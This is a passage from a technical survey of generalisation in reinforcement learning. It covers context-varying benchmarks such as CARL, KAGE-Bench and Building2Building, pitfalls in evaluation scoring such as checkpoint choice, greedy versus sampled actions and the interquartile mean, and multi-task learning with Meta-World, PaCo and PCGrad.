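With named factors, a researcher can say how a test context relates to the training contexts. Suppose a robot has to push crates across a floor, and each context sets the floor's friction coefficient and the crate's mass. The robot trains on seven contexts. Four have a 1 kg crate and friction of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The other three have friction of 0.8 and a crate of 2, 3 or 4 kg. The robot pushes the 1 kg crate at all four friction levels, but the heavier crates only on the roughest floor.

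| Test pair (friction, mass) | Type of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Interpolation | Friction lies between two training values, with the same mass |
| (0.8, 2.5) | Interpolation | Mass lies between two training values, with the same friction |
| (0.6, 2) | Combinatorial interpolation | Both values occurred in training, but never together |
| (0.2, 4) | Combinatorial interpolation | As above, but further from any training pair |
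| (0.8, 6) | Extrapolation in one factor | The crate is heavier than any in training |
| (0.1, 6) | Extrapolation in both factors | The floor is also more slippery than any in training |

Kirk and colleagues define combinatorial interpolation using the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. Here the hull is a triangle that includes (0.6, 2) but not (0.2, 4). But in their example with friction and gravity, they count any new pairing of values from the training ranges as combinatorial interpolation, and the table follows that broader usage.

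New combinations can be hard even when every individual value is familiar. The force needed to keep a crate sliding is roughly $10fm$ newtons, where $f$ is the friction coefficient and $m$ the mass. But a robot that learned the rule $10f + 8(m-1)$ would apply the right force in all seven training contexts. At $(f, m) = (0.2, 4)$, it would push with 26 newtons when 8 are enough. Training on even one heavy crate on a smoother floor, such as $(0.4, 3)$, would expose the mistake, because the rule gives 20 newtons and the correct force is 12.

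The wrong rule happens to be right for (0.8, 6), so extrapolation is not always harder than a new combination. Kirk and colleagues still expect extrapolation to be harder in general, and hardest for factors with no natural order, such as object type, where the training values don't indicate how to treat a new value.

### Physical constants as factors

*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) turns the fixed constants of well-known environments into factors that a researcher can change. A fuller study, *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022), describes 20 environments with a total of 145 factors. Most of the environments simulate machines and robots, but the collection also includes Super Mario levels and RNA design. For a robot that has to reach a target area, the factors include gravity, friction, joint stiffness, motor strength, torso mass and the distance to the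 target. Almost all the factors affect the dynamics, and only 4% affect the reward.

The first experiment used Pendulum, in which the agent swings a rod upright and balances it. Researchers had considered this problem solved for years. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the standard version with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions such as how hard to push. They changed one factor at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its normal value, without giving the agent the new value. Changing the range of starting angles or speeds made little difference, but changing gravity, the length of the rod, the maximum speed or the length of a simulation step caused failures. Performance fell gradually as the rod became very short or very long, but abruptly when the maximum speed dropped below about 0.7 times its normal value.

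Some of these settings may be difficult or impossible for any agent, so a lower return does not by itself show poor generalisation. Benjamins and colleagues therefore define an optimality gap, which compares a policy with the best one for each context:

$$\text{Optimality gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi^*_c, \mathcal{M}_c) - \mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right]$$

Here $\pi^*_c$ is an optimal policy for context $c$. Since the best return is usually unknown, they estimated it by training a separate specialist on each context. On CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, they compared 64 specialists with one general agent trained on all 64 pole lengths. The general agent's average return was at least 30 points lower, and it completed about 40% fewer episodes. Both kinds of agent were tested only on pole lengths they had trained on, so this loss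 comes from handling many contexts with one policy. The general agent also did worse on Pendulum, but by a smaller margin.

Benjamins and colleagues also tested new combinations by varying CartPole's pole length together with the time between the agent's actions. They used three training sets: a full rectangle of pairs, an L-shaped set like the one in the crate example, and a version of the L with wider arms. Agents did fairly well within their training ranges, and those trained on the rectangle also coped with many contexts outside it, but none reliably handled new combinations. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, so longer training might help.

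### Changes that affect only the image

Although changing the physics may change what the agent ought to do, a new background or camera angle should not, as long as the agent can still see what it needs. A drop in performance after such a visual change therefore points to a problem with how the agent processes the image. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of visual change to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. It varies the camera position, the colours of objects and the background, which it replaces with real video. A number from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the camera and colour changes, and the number of videos sets the variety of backgrounds. Each change can stay fixed during an episode or vary continuously.

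Stone and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary images, then introduced one kind of change at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6, and at a camera strength of only 0.2, which lets the camera shift by up to 18 degrees around and above the scene. Background changes were the most damaging, as blending in less than 10% of a video image halved the score.

Training new agents with the changes already present helped with camera movement and especially with backgrounds, but hardly at all with colours. Training on more videos improved performance on unseen videos only up to a point.

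The benchmark combines all three changes in both training and testing. The table shows average returns, out of a possible 1,000, for SAC and QT-Opt, a method that estimates the value of each action. Both trained on randomly cropped images, as in RAD.

| Visual changes | SAC with cropping | QT-Opt with cropping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 836 | 820 |
| Easy, fixed during an episode | 182 | 317 |
| Easy, moving | 270 | 343 |
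| Medium, fixed during an episode | 113 | 165 |
| Medium, moving | 89 | 103 |

These agents lost more than half of their return even in the easy setting. At medium strength with moving distractions, they barely outperformed agents whose camera faced away from the scene. The two algorithms performed about equally on clean images, but QT-Opt was clearly better in the easy setting, so a ranking from clean images may not hold elsewhere. These figures measure how hard it is to learn amid distractions more than how well a trained policy transfers.

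The three changes together also reduced returns more than their separate effects would suggest. With easy, moving changes, QT-Opt kept 80% of its return when only the camera varied, 97% when only the colours varied and 87% when only the background varied. If these losses were independent, it would have kept 68% with all three, but it kept 42%. Testing each factor alone can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is.

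*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) divides visual change more finely. Its environment is a simple platform game in which the agent runs right and jumps over obstacles. The game has 93 adjustable parameters and runs at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, although training an agent is far slower. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test versions. The two versions in each pair have identical physics and rewards but differ in one visual parameter, such as the background image, the agent's appearance or the brightness.

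Cherepanov and colleagues show mathematically that a visual change of this kind is equivalent to a change of policy in the original game. Suppose the agent reacts only to the current image $o$, and let $P(o|s,c)$ be the probability that state $s$ looks like $o$ in visual context $c$. The agent's behaviour in each state is then

$$\pi_c(a|s) = \sum_o \pi(a|o)\,P(o|s,c)$$

For example, an agent at the edge of a pit might jump with probability 0.95 against a black background and 0.3 against a purple one. Its results with the purple background will match those of an agent that plays with the black background but jumps at that point only 30% of the time. Since only the background differs, the whole drop in performance comes from how the agent responds to the new image.

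A PPO agent trained for 25 million steps in each of ten runs per pair. An agent succeeded if it covered nearly the full distance. The table groups the results by six kinds of change and gives each drop in performance as a share of the training result.

| What changed | Success in training version | Success in test version | Drop in success | Drop in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
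| Distracting objects | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% | 4% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% | 30% |
| Colour of the platforms | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 81% | 21% |
| Image filters | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% | 12% |

In every group, agents still covered most of the distance they had managed in training, but with new platform colours, lighting or filters they finished less than a third of the time. A policy that always presses right and jump, without looking at the screen, succeeds 59% of the time but earns a very poor return because jumping is penalised. Agents facing unfamiliar filters therefore succeeded less often than this policy. The new images led them to choose worse actions, rather than merely depriving them of information.

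The averages hide large differences within a group. Agents trained on a black background lost 99% of their success when tested on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, but those trained on red, green and blue lost only 19%. Agents trained on three background pictures lost nothing on a fourth. Among the distracting objects, 27 kinds of animated character had no effect, while seven shapes that looked exactly like the agent cut success by 92%.

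The order of the groups is specific to this benchmark, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial run with the same kind of agent, and the platform group contains only one pair. They also recorded each agent's best result at any point in training, separately for the two versions. This favours the agent, since someone deploying it would not know which point in training gave the best policy for unfamiliar images.

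Methods that help with one kind of visual change can also make the task harder to learn. Cropping was essential in the Distracting Control Suite, but PPO agents trained on randomly cropped and resized images failed to learn the platform game, as did agents using three other robustness methods. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute this to the agent's need to judge exact distances to cliffs and obstacles. Covering parts of the image with random colours, which leaves positions intact, improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs, though large drops remained.

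### From robots to buildings

Most of these benchmarks use games or simulated robots, but *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) uses heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Buildings obey the same laws of heat and energy but differ in size, insulation, climate and equipment. The benchmark has 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types: houses, restaurants, warehouses, shops, small offices and medium offices. An agent controls 2 actuators in a house and 36 in a medium office. It observes the weather, the time, the indoor temperatures and the energy used.

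At each five-minute step, the reward is

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left(T_z - T_z^{target}\right)^2 - w_E\,\frac{E}{\tau_E}$$

The first term penalises the difference between the actual and target temperatures, averaged over the building's $Z$ zones. The second penalises energy use $E$, relative to the typical use $\tau_E$ of a conventional controller in that type of building and climate. The weight $w_E$ sets the importance of energy use.

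The benchmark separates four kinds of change. In the first, the building stays the same while the target temperature or the weight given to energy use changes. In the second, the goal stays the same while the climate and construction change. In the third, an agent that has learned to control only the air flow may also have to control the air's temperature. In the fourth, the agent moves to another type of building, with different sensors and actuators. Several factors can change together within each kind. A new office, for example, may be larger, colder and less well insulated, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of a single physical quantity.

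Taboga and colleagues score an agent by dividing its total reward by that of a conventional controller. Both totals are negative, so a score below 1 means the agent outperformed the controller. The scores vary widely even without transfer. PPO agents trained and tested on the same house, with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty, had a median score of 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other.

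In the main transfer experiment, 100 specialists each trained on one of 100 test houses. Two general agents trained on other houses, switching to a new one after each 90-day winter episode. One received no description of the house, while the other received five facts about it, including its floor area and year of construction. The specialists did substantially better than both general agents, and the one given these facts came second. Both general agents kept most houses near the target temperature but failed badly in a few. An average over all houses would understate how serious these failures are for the people living there.

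Taboga and colleagues also trained a single policy on shops, restaurants and two types of office. They used a transformer because it can process a separate set of numbers for each room and piece of equipment, whereas an ordinary network needs a fixed number of inputs and outputs. The policy beat the conventional controller in some, but not all, of 20 unseen buildings.

### Showing the agent its context

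Knowing a house's floor area and age helped the general agent, as Irpan and Song's argument about hidden gravity would suggest. Benjamins and colleagues call a state a conflict state if two contexts require different actions in it. They show that, because such states can occur, an optimal policy for any collection of contexts is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can depend on the context.

However, this guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and adding the context to the observation does not ensure that training will find that policy. Benjamins and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker in surroundings of varying viscosity. Agents that could observe the context learned faster, reached higher returns and failed less often in testing. But only the agent that saw just the viscosity avoided a large drop in test performance. An agent that received all the walker's factors,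 including those that never changed, did not.

Knowing the context made no meaningful difference to the average return on Pendulum with rods of different lengths. The informed agents did better at some unseen lengths, and the uninformed agent did far better at others. The uninformed agent also did much better on CartPole when gravity and pole length varied together. Benjamins and colleagues suspect the effects of gravity and pole length cancelled out, so the agent could act well without knowing either.

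One result from Ndir and colleagues, who used some of the same environments, fits the idea of conflict states. In MountainCar, they varied the engine's power and included negative values, which reverse the effect of pressing the accelerator, so the same position can require opposite actions. Agents that knew the power had an area under the training reward curve of about 1.1 million, compared with 1,722 for those that did not. On CartPole, where only the time between actions varied, the two kinds of agent performed almost equally.

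On the four-legged robot, by contrast, agents performed much worse when given the torso mass. They could in principle have ignored the extra number, so the difficulty must lie in learning to use it. Biedenkapp, in *Contextual Intelligence* (2026), notes that appending the context to the observation can change how learning proceeds and may require very different training settings. One alternative is a hypernetwork, which takes the context as input and outputs the weights of the policy network. The context then changes how the policy responds to every observation instead of being one more input to the policy.

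Ndir and colleagues had agents infer the context instead. A second network, the encoder, summarises a sample of past states, actions and outcomes as a few numbers, which the policy receives with its observation. Earlier methods trained the encoder to predict the next state, then froze it before training the policy. Ndir and colleagues trained the two together, so that the summary would contain what was useful for choosing actions rather than everything about the physics. On the four-legged robot, this agent scored about 8% higher than the one given no context. On MountainCar, it reached less than half the score of the agent that was given the engine's power.

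These are training scores, which may overstate how well the inferred context works. During training, the encoder can draw on all stored experience from the same context, including earlier episodes. In a zero-shot test, it has only the current episode, so the agent must start acting before it has any evidence about the context. Meta-learning benchmarks address the easier problem in which an agent can carry its experience into further attempts at the same task.

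Biedenkapp, who also worked on CARL, argues that researchers have treated context too uniformly. He proposes separating allogenic contexts, which the environment imposes, from autogenic ones, which arise from the agent's own behaviour or internal condition. Allogenic contexts, such as gravity, the weight of a load and the layout of a building, usually stay constant but can change suddenly, as when a robot steps from pavement onto grass. Autogenic contexts, such as battery charge, worn joints and a sub-task the agent has set itself, tend to change gradually as the agent acts.

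This meaning of context is broader than the one used for the benchmarks above, where context stays fixed throughout an episode. In a standard decision process, battery charge would be part of the state, so the agent could already base its actions on it. The argument for a separate category is that slowly changing quantities may need different learning mechanisms from fast-changing ones such as joint angles. Biedenkapp suggests processing the two in separate parts of the network, but offers no experiments to show that this works better.

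The distinction would also complicate test design. A researcher can reserve some values of gravity for testing because the agent cannot influence them. Battery charge, however, depends on what the agent does, so a policy that uses little power may never run the battery nearly flat in training, while a wasteful one often will. Two agents trained under identical conditions could then differ in which test contexts are new to them.

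## What a generalisation score measures

A benchmark score depends partly on how researchers turn thousands of episodes into one number. They decide which version of the network to test, how it chooses its actions, how many levels and training runs to average over, and what scale to use. These decisions can change an agent's score considerably and reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Choosing the network to test

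Researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as it changes during training. Scoring the agent at the end of training is fairly safe. Some researchers instead report the highest score from any checkpoint, which reflects luck as well as skill. If ten checkpoints all have a true score of 50, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, the highest measured score will average about 58.

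*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a ranking that this practice reversed. On Atari 100k, which allows an agent two to three hours of play in each of 26 games, the method CURL appeared to beat another method, DER. But CURL's published scores came from a protocol similar to taking the maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL.

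Papers still differ in which checkpoints they use for their scores. *SUAF* (2026) averages over the last three. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents every 20,000 steps and reports scores from the step with the highest combined result across all tasks. Choosing one step for all tasks reduces the effect of luck compared with choosing the best step for each, but the choice still depends on the test scores.

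### Sampling actions or taking the likeliest

In sampled evaluation, the agent draws each action at random according to its policy's probabilities, while in greedy evaluation it always takes the most likely action. The two behave almost identically if one action has a probability of 0.99, but very differently if moving left has a probability of 0.40 and moving right has 0.35. Procgen researchers usually sample, but *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a deterministic policy for its tests. Methods that estimate the value of each action are normally greedy by design.

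Greedy play can be a poor choice on unfamiliar levels. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020), agents that always took the highest-valued move solved almost none of the new levels. The paper attributes this to determinism, which it says magnifies any error in the estimated values. Ghosh and colleagues' clothing-picture agent had the same weakness and kept repeating its wrong guesses.

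Some methods rely on varied behaviour at test time. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained several agents to collect reward and another to visit as many different situations as possible. The combined agent follows the reward-seeking agents when they agree on an action and explores when they don't. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83% of new levels in Maze, where the previous best was 66%, and 74% in Heist. The exploring agent's own score was 1.7% lower on new mazes than on training mazes, compared with 38.8% lower for an agent trained on the game's reward.

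### Averaging over levels and runs

The number of test episodes limits the precision of a score. Heist gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. If an agent completes 30% of levels, its average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.46 points. Over 2,500 episodes, the number Trumpp and colleagues used, the standard error is about 0.09.

More episodes give a more precise score for one trained network, but they don't show how well the method would do if someone trained it again. Estimating that takes several runs, each a complete training from a new random start. Most studies use three to ten. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five methods 100 times on Atari 100k, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the results varied. They found that median scores needed about 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, which is impractical for most research projects.

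They recommend reporting a bootstrap confidence interval, which works with fewer runs. A program draws runs at random from each game's results many times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score each time. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed Procgen results with ten runs per game. They estimated the probability that, in a randomly chosen game, a method would beat an earlier one it was reported to improve on. For several of these reported improvements, the probability was only 50–70%. For UCB-DrAC against PLR, it was 40–50%.

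### Putting games on one scale

A return of 10 is a perfect score in Maze but a mediocre one in StarPilot, so researchers have to rescale returns before averaging across games. Cobbe and colleagues defined Procgen's normalised return as

$$R_{norm} = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}$$

where $R$ is the agent's average return and the other two values are constants for each game and difficulty mode. In easy mode, Miner's constants are 1.5 and 13, so a return of 5.93 becomes $(5.93 - 1.5)/(13 - 1.5) = 0.39$.

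For most games, $R_{max}$ is the highest possible return. For three others, it is an average of the best achievable returns on many generated levels. For StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical maximum is unclear, it is the return of a PPO agent after 8 billion training steps.

$R_{min}$ is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. Such an agent can still learn useful habits, such as heading right in CoinRun, so a score of 0 can be better than random play, although Trumpp and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. In CoinRun's easy mode, the blind agent earns 5, while Keshari measured 3.28 for random play on new levels, which is a normalised score of −0.34.

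Some later papers divided each return by PPO's return instead, which gives great weight to games where PPO does badly. If PPO scores 1 in one game and 10 in another, a gain of 2 points counts as 200% in the first and 20% in the second. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games could dominate the averages, and recommended using Procgen's constants.

### The interquartile mean

To combine the normalised scores, Agarwal and colleagues recommend pooling every run of every game and taking the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half. With $n$ scores in increasing order, $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(n)}$, and $n$ divisible by 4,

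$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)}$$

Five runs of each of Procgen's 16 games give 80 scores, of which the middle 40 count.

A very high score in one game can dominate the mean. On the full Atari benchmark, two methods scored more than 50 times the human level in a single game. The median has the opposite problem, since an agent could score zero in nearly half the games without changing it. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to extremes than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median. Procgen's designers preferred the plain mean because they had made the games similarly difficult and saw no need to guard against outliers.

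Keshari's PPO agents had average normalised test scores of −0.10, −0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.14, 0.26, 0.39 and 0.72 in eight games. The mean is 0.19. If each average is treated as a single run, the interquartile mean is 0.13, because it leaves out the two lowest scores (Heist and Dodgeball) and the two highest (Miner and FruitBot).

As this example suggests, trimming can remove whole games rather than unlucky runs. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that on Atari 100k, nearly all the runs of some games fell in the same trimmed quarter, either the top or the bottom. It argues that the measure gives researchers little reason to improve performance on the hardest games.

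Rare failures can also disappear from a summary score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Discarding those runs would make the method look more reliable than it is. In *SUN* (2026), one version of the proposed method ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median on one measure, because some of its runs collapsed in the two hardest mazes.

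### What the generalisation gap leaves out

The generalisation gap measures how much an agent's score drops on new levels, but it does not measure how well the agent plays. Random play has a gap near zero because it scores equally badly on training and test levels. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of the gaps on Procgen were small only because training and test scores were both poor.

Two of Keshari's results show that the gap between training and test scores can be close to zero whether or not agents have learned to play well. In BossFight, where 13 is a perfect score, agents with the standard network played poorly on both sets of levels, averaging 0.42 on training levels and 0.37 on new ones, a gap of 0.05. In StarPilot, the gap was −0.23, but agents had learned to play well, averaging about 18 on both sets, more than ten times the return of random play.

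A better agent can also have a larger generalisation gap. After longer training with a different configuration, the test return of StarPilot agents rose from 18.35 to 27.87, while their gap grew to 2.11.

Kirk and colleagues still see reasons to report the gap between training and test performance. Benchmark games usually differ greatly from the tasks people want agents to do, so how well a method's training results carry over may matter more than its test score on a game. Someone deploying an agent may prefer a slightly lower test return if it is closer to the training return, since performance may then be more predictable. Researchers can also use the gap to identify a method that reduces overfitting but lowers training performance, and might combine it with one that improves training.

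These arguments hold only if a small gap on one benchmark stays small elsewhere, and if training and testing have comparable rewards and similarly difficult levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods first by test performance, on benchmarks chosen for a specific problem. They would use the gap to compare methods with similar test scores, or when predictability matters more than the highest expected return.

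### Comparing agents with random play

Keshari measured the returns of a random policy, which chose uniformly among the 15 actions, as a baseline for the agent's returns on both training and new levels. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, about a third of the standard amount. Two network designs, each run three times per game, gave 48 final checkpoints. He tested every checkpoint with sampled and greedy actions, over 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on new ones.

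The table shows average returns on new levels. The last column gives the result of a statistical test that corrects for comparing eight games.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions | Sampled compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | Better |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | Better |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | Inconclusive |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | Better |
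| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | Better |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | Better |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | Inconclusive |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | Inconclusive |

In Miner, a robot digs for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. Agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but the same networks scored about half as much as random play when they chose actions greedily. Both results held in all six runs. The greedy agents also had the smaller generalisation gap, 0.61 compared with 1.55, so a comparison based on the gap alone would rank them higher even though they played worse than random.

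Greedy agents may do badly because they repeat a failing sequence of moves that a random agent would eventually break. Another possible cause is that several Procgen actions can have the same effect. If three actions that all move the robot left have a probability of 0.15 each, and moving up has 0.20, a greedy agent moves up even though the total probability of moving left is 0.45. Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most likely move. The return on Miner was still only 0.47, which makes repeated failure the more plausible explanation but does not prove it.

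Across the eight games, the mean normalised test score was 0.19 with sampled actions and 0.05 with greedy ones. But greedy play was better in all six FruitBot runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

In Heist, sampled agents completed about 29% of new levels, random play 32% and greedy agents 5%. The difference between sampled and random play was too small to distinguish from chance, but the data were also insufficient to show that the two were equally good. Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, using more parallel copies of the game. Their sampled return on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, well above random play's 3.54, but their return on new levels was 3.00, close to random play's 3.15. The gap between training and new levels grew from 1.54 to 3.94 without any measurable change in performance on new levels.

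Other researchers have also struggled with Heist. In the original Procgen experiments, which used a different test procedure, easy-mode test returns ended near 2, according to Keshari's reading of the published graph. Zisselman and colleagues note that methods such as UCB-DrAC had brought little improvement. Their own method reached a 74% success rate, which shows that agents can generalise in Heist after training on 200 levels.

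Keshari also examined entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions. High entropy does not necessarily mean that an agent has learned little, so comparing its returns with random play is a more direct check. By his cut-offs, six of the eight games had intermediate or high entropy, including Miner and FruitBot, where sampled agents clearly beat random play. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from choices between actions with identical effects.

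### The evaluation code

Keshari examined the code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-style agents. In nine, the testing code did not explicitly specify sampling. Some inherited it from a default setting, while others reused the action-selection procedure from training.

Six of the eleven projects reported a running average of test episodes played during training. This average mixes results from several versions of the network, so it does not describe any one checkpoint. Keshari found no project that used different procedures for its training and test scores. He examined the code rather than the results in the papers, and he does not claim that any published number is wrong.

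His experiments were limited to one learning algorithm, half of Procgen's games and three runs per network design, and he ran them alone as an independent researcher. The training budget was small, and the agents were weak by current standards. He omitted the usual rescaling of rewards during training, which may have lowered the scores further. He also wrote his analysis plan after seeing initial results. The greedy results in Miner might not hold for agents with more training, though in Heist greedy agents still scored below random play on new levels after 25 million steps.

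Random play is also an easy standard to beat. Dodgeball agents beat it with a return of 1.09, which is less than the 1.5 that Procgen's blind agent got. Beating random play shows that an agent has learned something that works on new levels, but the agent may still play badly.

### What to report with a gap

Readers can interpret a generalisation gap if the report gives:

- the training and test returns, with the return of random play on both sets of levels;
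- the checkpoint, and how the researchers chose it;
- whether the agent sampled its actions or took the likeliest, with the same rule for both sets;
- the number of test episodes, and the seeds that determine which levels the agent plays;
- the number of training runs, with a confidence interval;
- the normalisation constants and the method of averaging across games;
- the statistical tests, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results.

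## Training one agent on many tasks

The agents described so far each had one task to perform under varying conditions, such as reaching a coin on new levels or heating an unfamiliar house. In multi-task reinforcement learning, one network has to learn several tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, and researchers then test it on those same tasks.

### The objective and the task label

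With $N$ tasks, training searches for the policy with the highest average return:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t^{i}\right]$$

Here $r_t^i$ is the reward at step $t$ of an episode in task $i$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the last step. The policy $\pi(a|s,z_i)$ receives a label $z_i$ that identifies the task.

The label is essential when tasks look the same. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) gives the example of RoboDesk, a set of simulated desk tasks. The agent observes the positions and speeds of the robot and the objects, but these don't show which object it should move.

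A high score on the training tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will do on new ones, and it doesn't show that learning one task helped with the others. A program that used the task label to switch between 50 separately trained networks would match those networks' scores without sharing anything between tasks. To find out whether sharing helps, researchers have to compare the joint agent with single-task agents that had the same amount of practice.

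### From Atari to a robot arm

Early work used video games. DeepMind, for example, trained single agents on dozens of Atari games and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Atari games have little in common, and Meta-World's designers noted that many researchers had found that learning some games made an agent worse at others. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trained one agent on 26 Atari games and compared it with 26 agents each trained on one game. Relative to human players, the single agent had a higher mean score but a lower median. Large gains in a few games would produce this pattern.

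Meta-World instead gives one simulated robot arm 50 tasks at the same table. An action is four numbers, three to move the hand and one to open or close the gripper. An observation is 39 numbers. Eighteen of them describe the hand, the gripper and up to two objects, another 18 give the same measurements from the previous step, and the last three give the position of the goal. If a task has only one object, the numbers for the second are zero.

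The tasks share movements such as reaching, pushing and grasping. Opening a door and opening a drawer both involve pulling, but the door swings and the drawer slides. Within each task, the positions of the objects and goals can vary. If the positions were fixed, the agent could learn to identify a door by its location alone. Varying them also makes the tasks overlap, so closing a drawer and pushing a block sometimes require almost the same movement.

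MT10 has ten of the tasks, including pushing, picking up and placing an object, opening a window and inserting a peg, and MT50 has all 50. (Two other sets, ML10 and ML45, hold out some tasks for testing and are used for meta-learning.) The score is the success rate averaged over tasks. An attempt usually counts as a success if the object comes close enough to its goal at any point in the episode, though some researchers consider only its final position.

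Published scores also differ in whether the positions vary. According to *PaCo* (2022), the original multi-task sets fixed the goal in each task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues considered this unrealistic and used random goals instead. Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the documentation for the current software, still describes the positions as fixed, whereas *Meta-World+* describes them as random and reports tests with 50 goal positions per task. The same score is easier to achieve with fixed goals, so results from the two settings shouldn't share a table.

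Sun and colleagues also compared joint agents with specialists. On MT10 with random goals, specialists trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) averaged 61.9% after 2 million steps each. A single SAC agent trained on all the tasks, with the same 2 million steps per task, reached 62.9%, so sharing a network brought almost no benefit. Their method, PaCo, reached 85.4%. It stores five complete sets of network weights, and each task uses its own weighted mixture of them, so the amount of sharing can vary between tasks. PaCo did better than specialists given the same amount of training, but specialists trained for 5 million steps each reached about 95%.

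### How tasks interfere

Differences in reward size are one source of interference between tasks. In the first version of Meta-World, the reward for picking up and placing an object rose to about 1,200 per step. If a second task gives at most 10 per step, improving the first by 1% adds 12, more than the agent would gain by mastering the second. A network that predicts rewards by minimising squared error has the same problem. A 1% error on the first task adds $12^2 = 144$ to the loss, while predicting 0 instead of 10 on the second adds only 100.

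In extreme cases, one task's loss explodes during training and ruins learning on the other tasks, because they all share weights. Some researchers dealt with this by stopping the run and starting again. PaCo temporarily leaves out the affected task's loss and gives that task a new mixture, made from the mixtures of the tasks that are training normally. Sun and colleagues found that these resets raised the average success rate over ten runs from 71.6% to 85.4% and reduced the standard deviation from 25.7 to 4.5 points.

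Tasks can also interfere when their rewards are the same size. The gradient of a task's loss is the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Two tasks' gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. A small training step on one task alone then increases the other task's loss.

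Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflicting task gradients are harmless by themselves, because adding them gives a reasonable compromise. They expect problems when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. A step then helps the task with the larger gradient less than the gradients predict, and harms the other task more than they predict.

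Their method, PCGrad, changes the gradients before adding them. If task $i$'s gradient $g_i$ conflicts with task $j$'s gradient $g_j$, PCGrad replaces it with

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

This removes the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$ and keeps the rest. Take a network with only two weights, and let the gradients be $g_1 = (6, 2)$ for opening a drawer and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ for pressing a button. Their dot product is $-6 + 2 = -4$, so they conflict. The squared lengths are 40 and 2, which gives

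$$g_1' = (6,2) + \tfrac{4}{2}(-1,1) = (4,4)$$

$$g_2' = (-1,1) + \tfrac{4}{40}(6,2) = (-0.4,\,1.2)$$

The ordinary update uses the sum of the original gradients, $(5, 3)$, and PCGrad uses the sum of the new ones, $(3.6, 5.2)$. The table shows the effect of one step with a learning rate of 0.01, ignoring curvature.

| Update | Change in drawer loss | Change in button loss | Change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
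| Ordinary | −0.360 | +0.020 | −0.340 |
| PCGrad | −0.320 | −0.016 | −0.336 |

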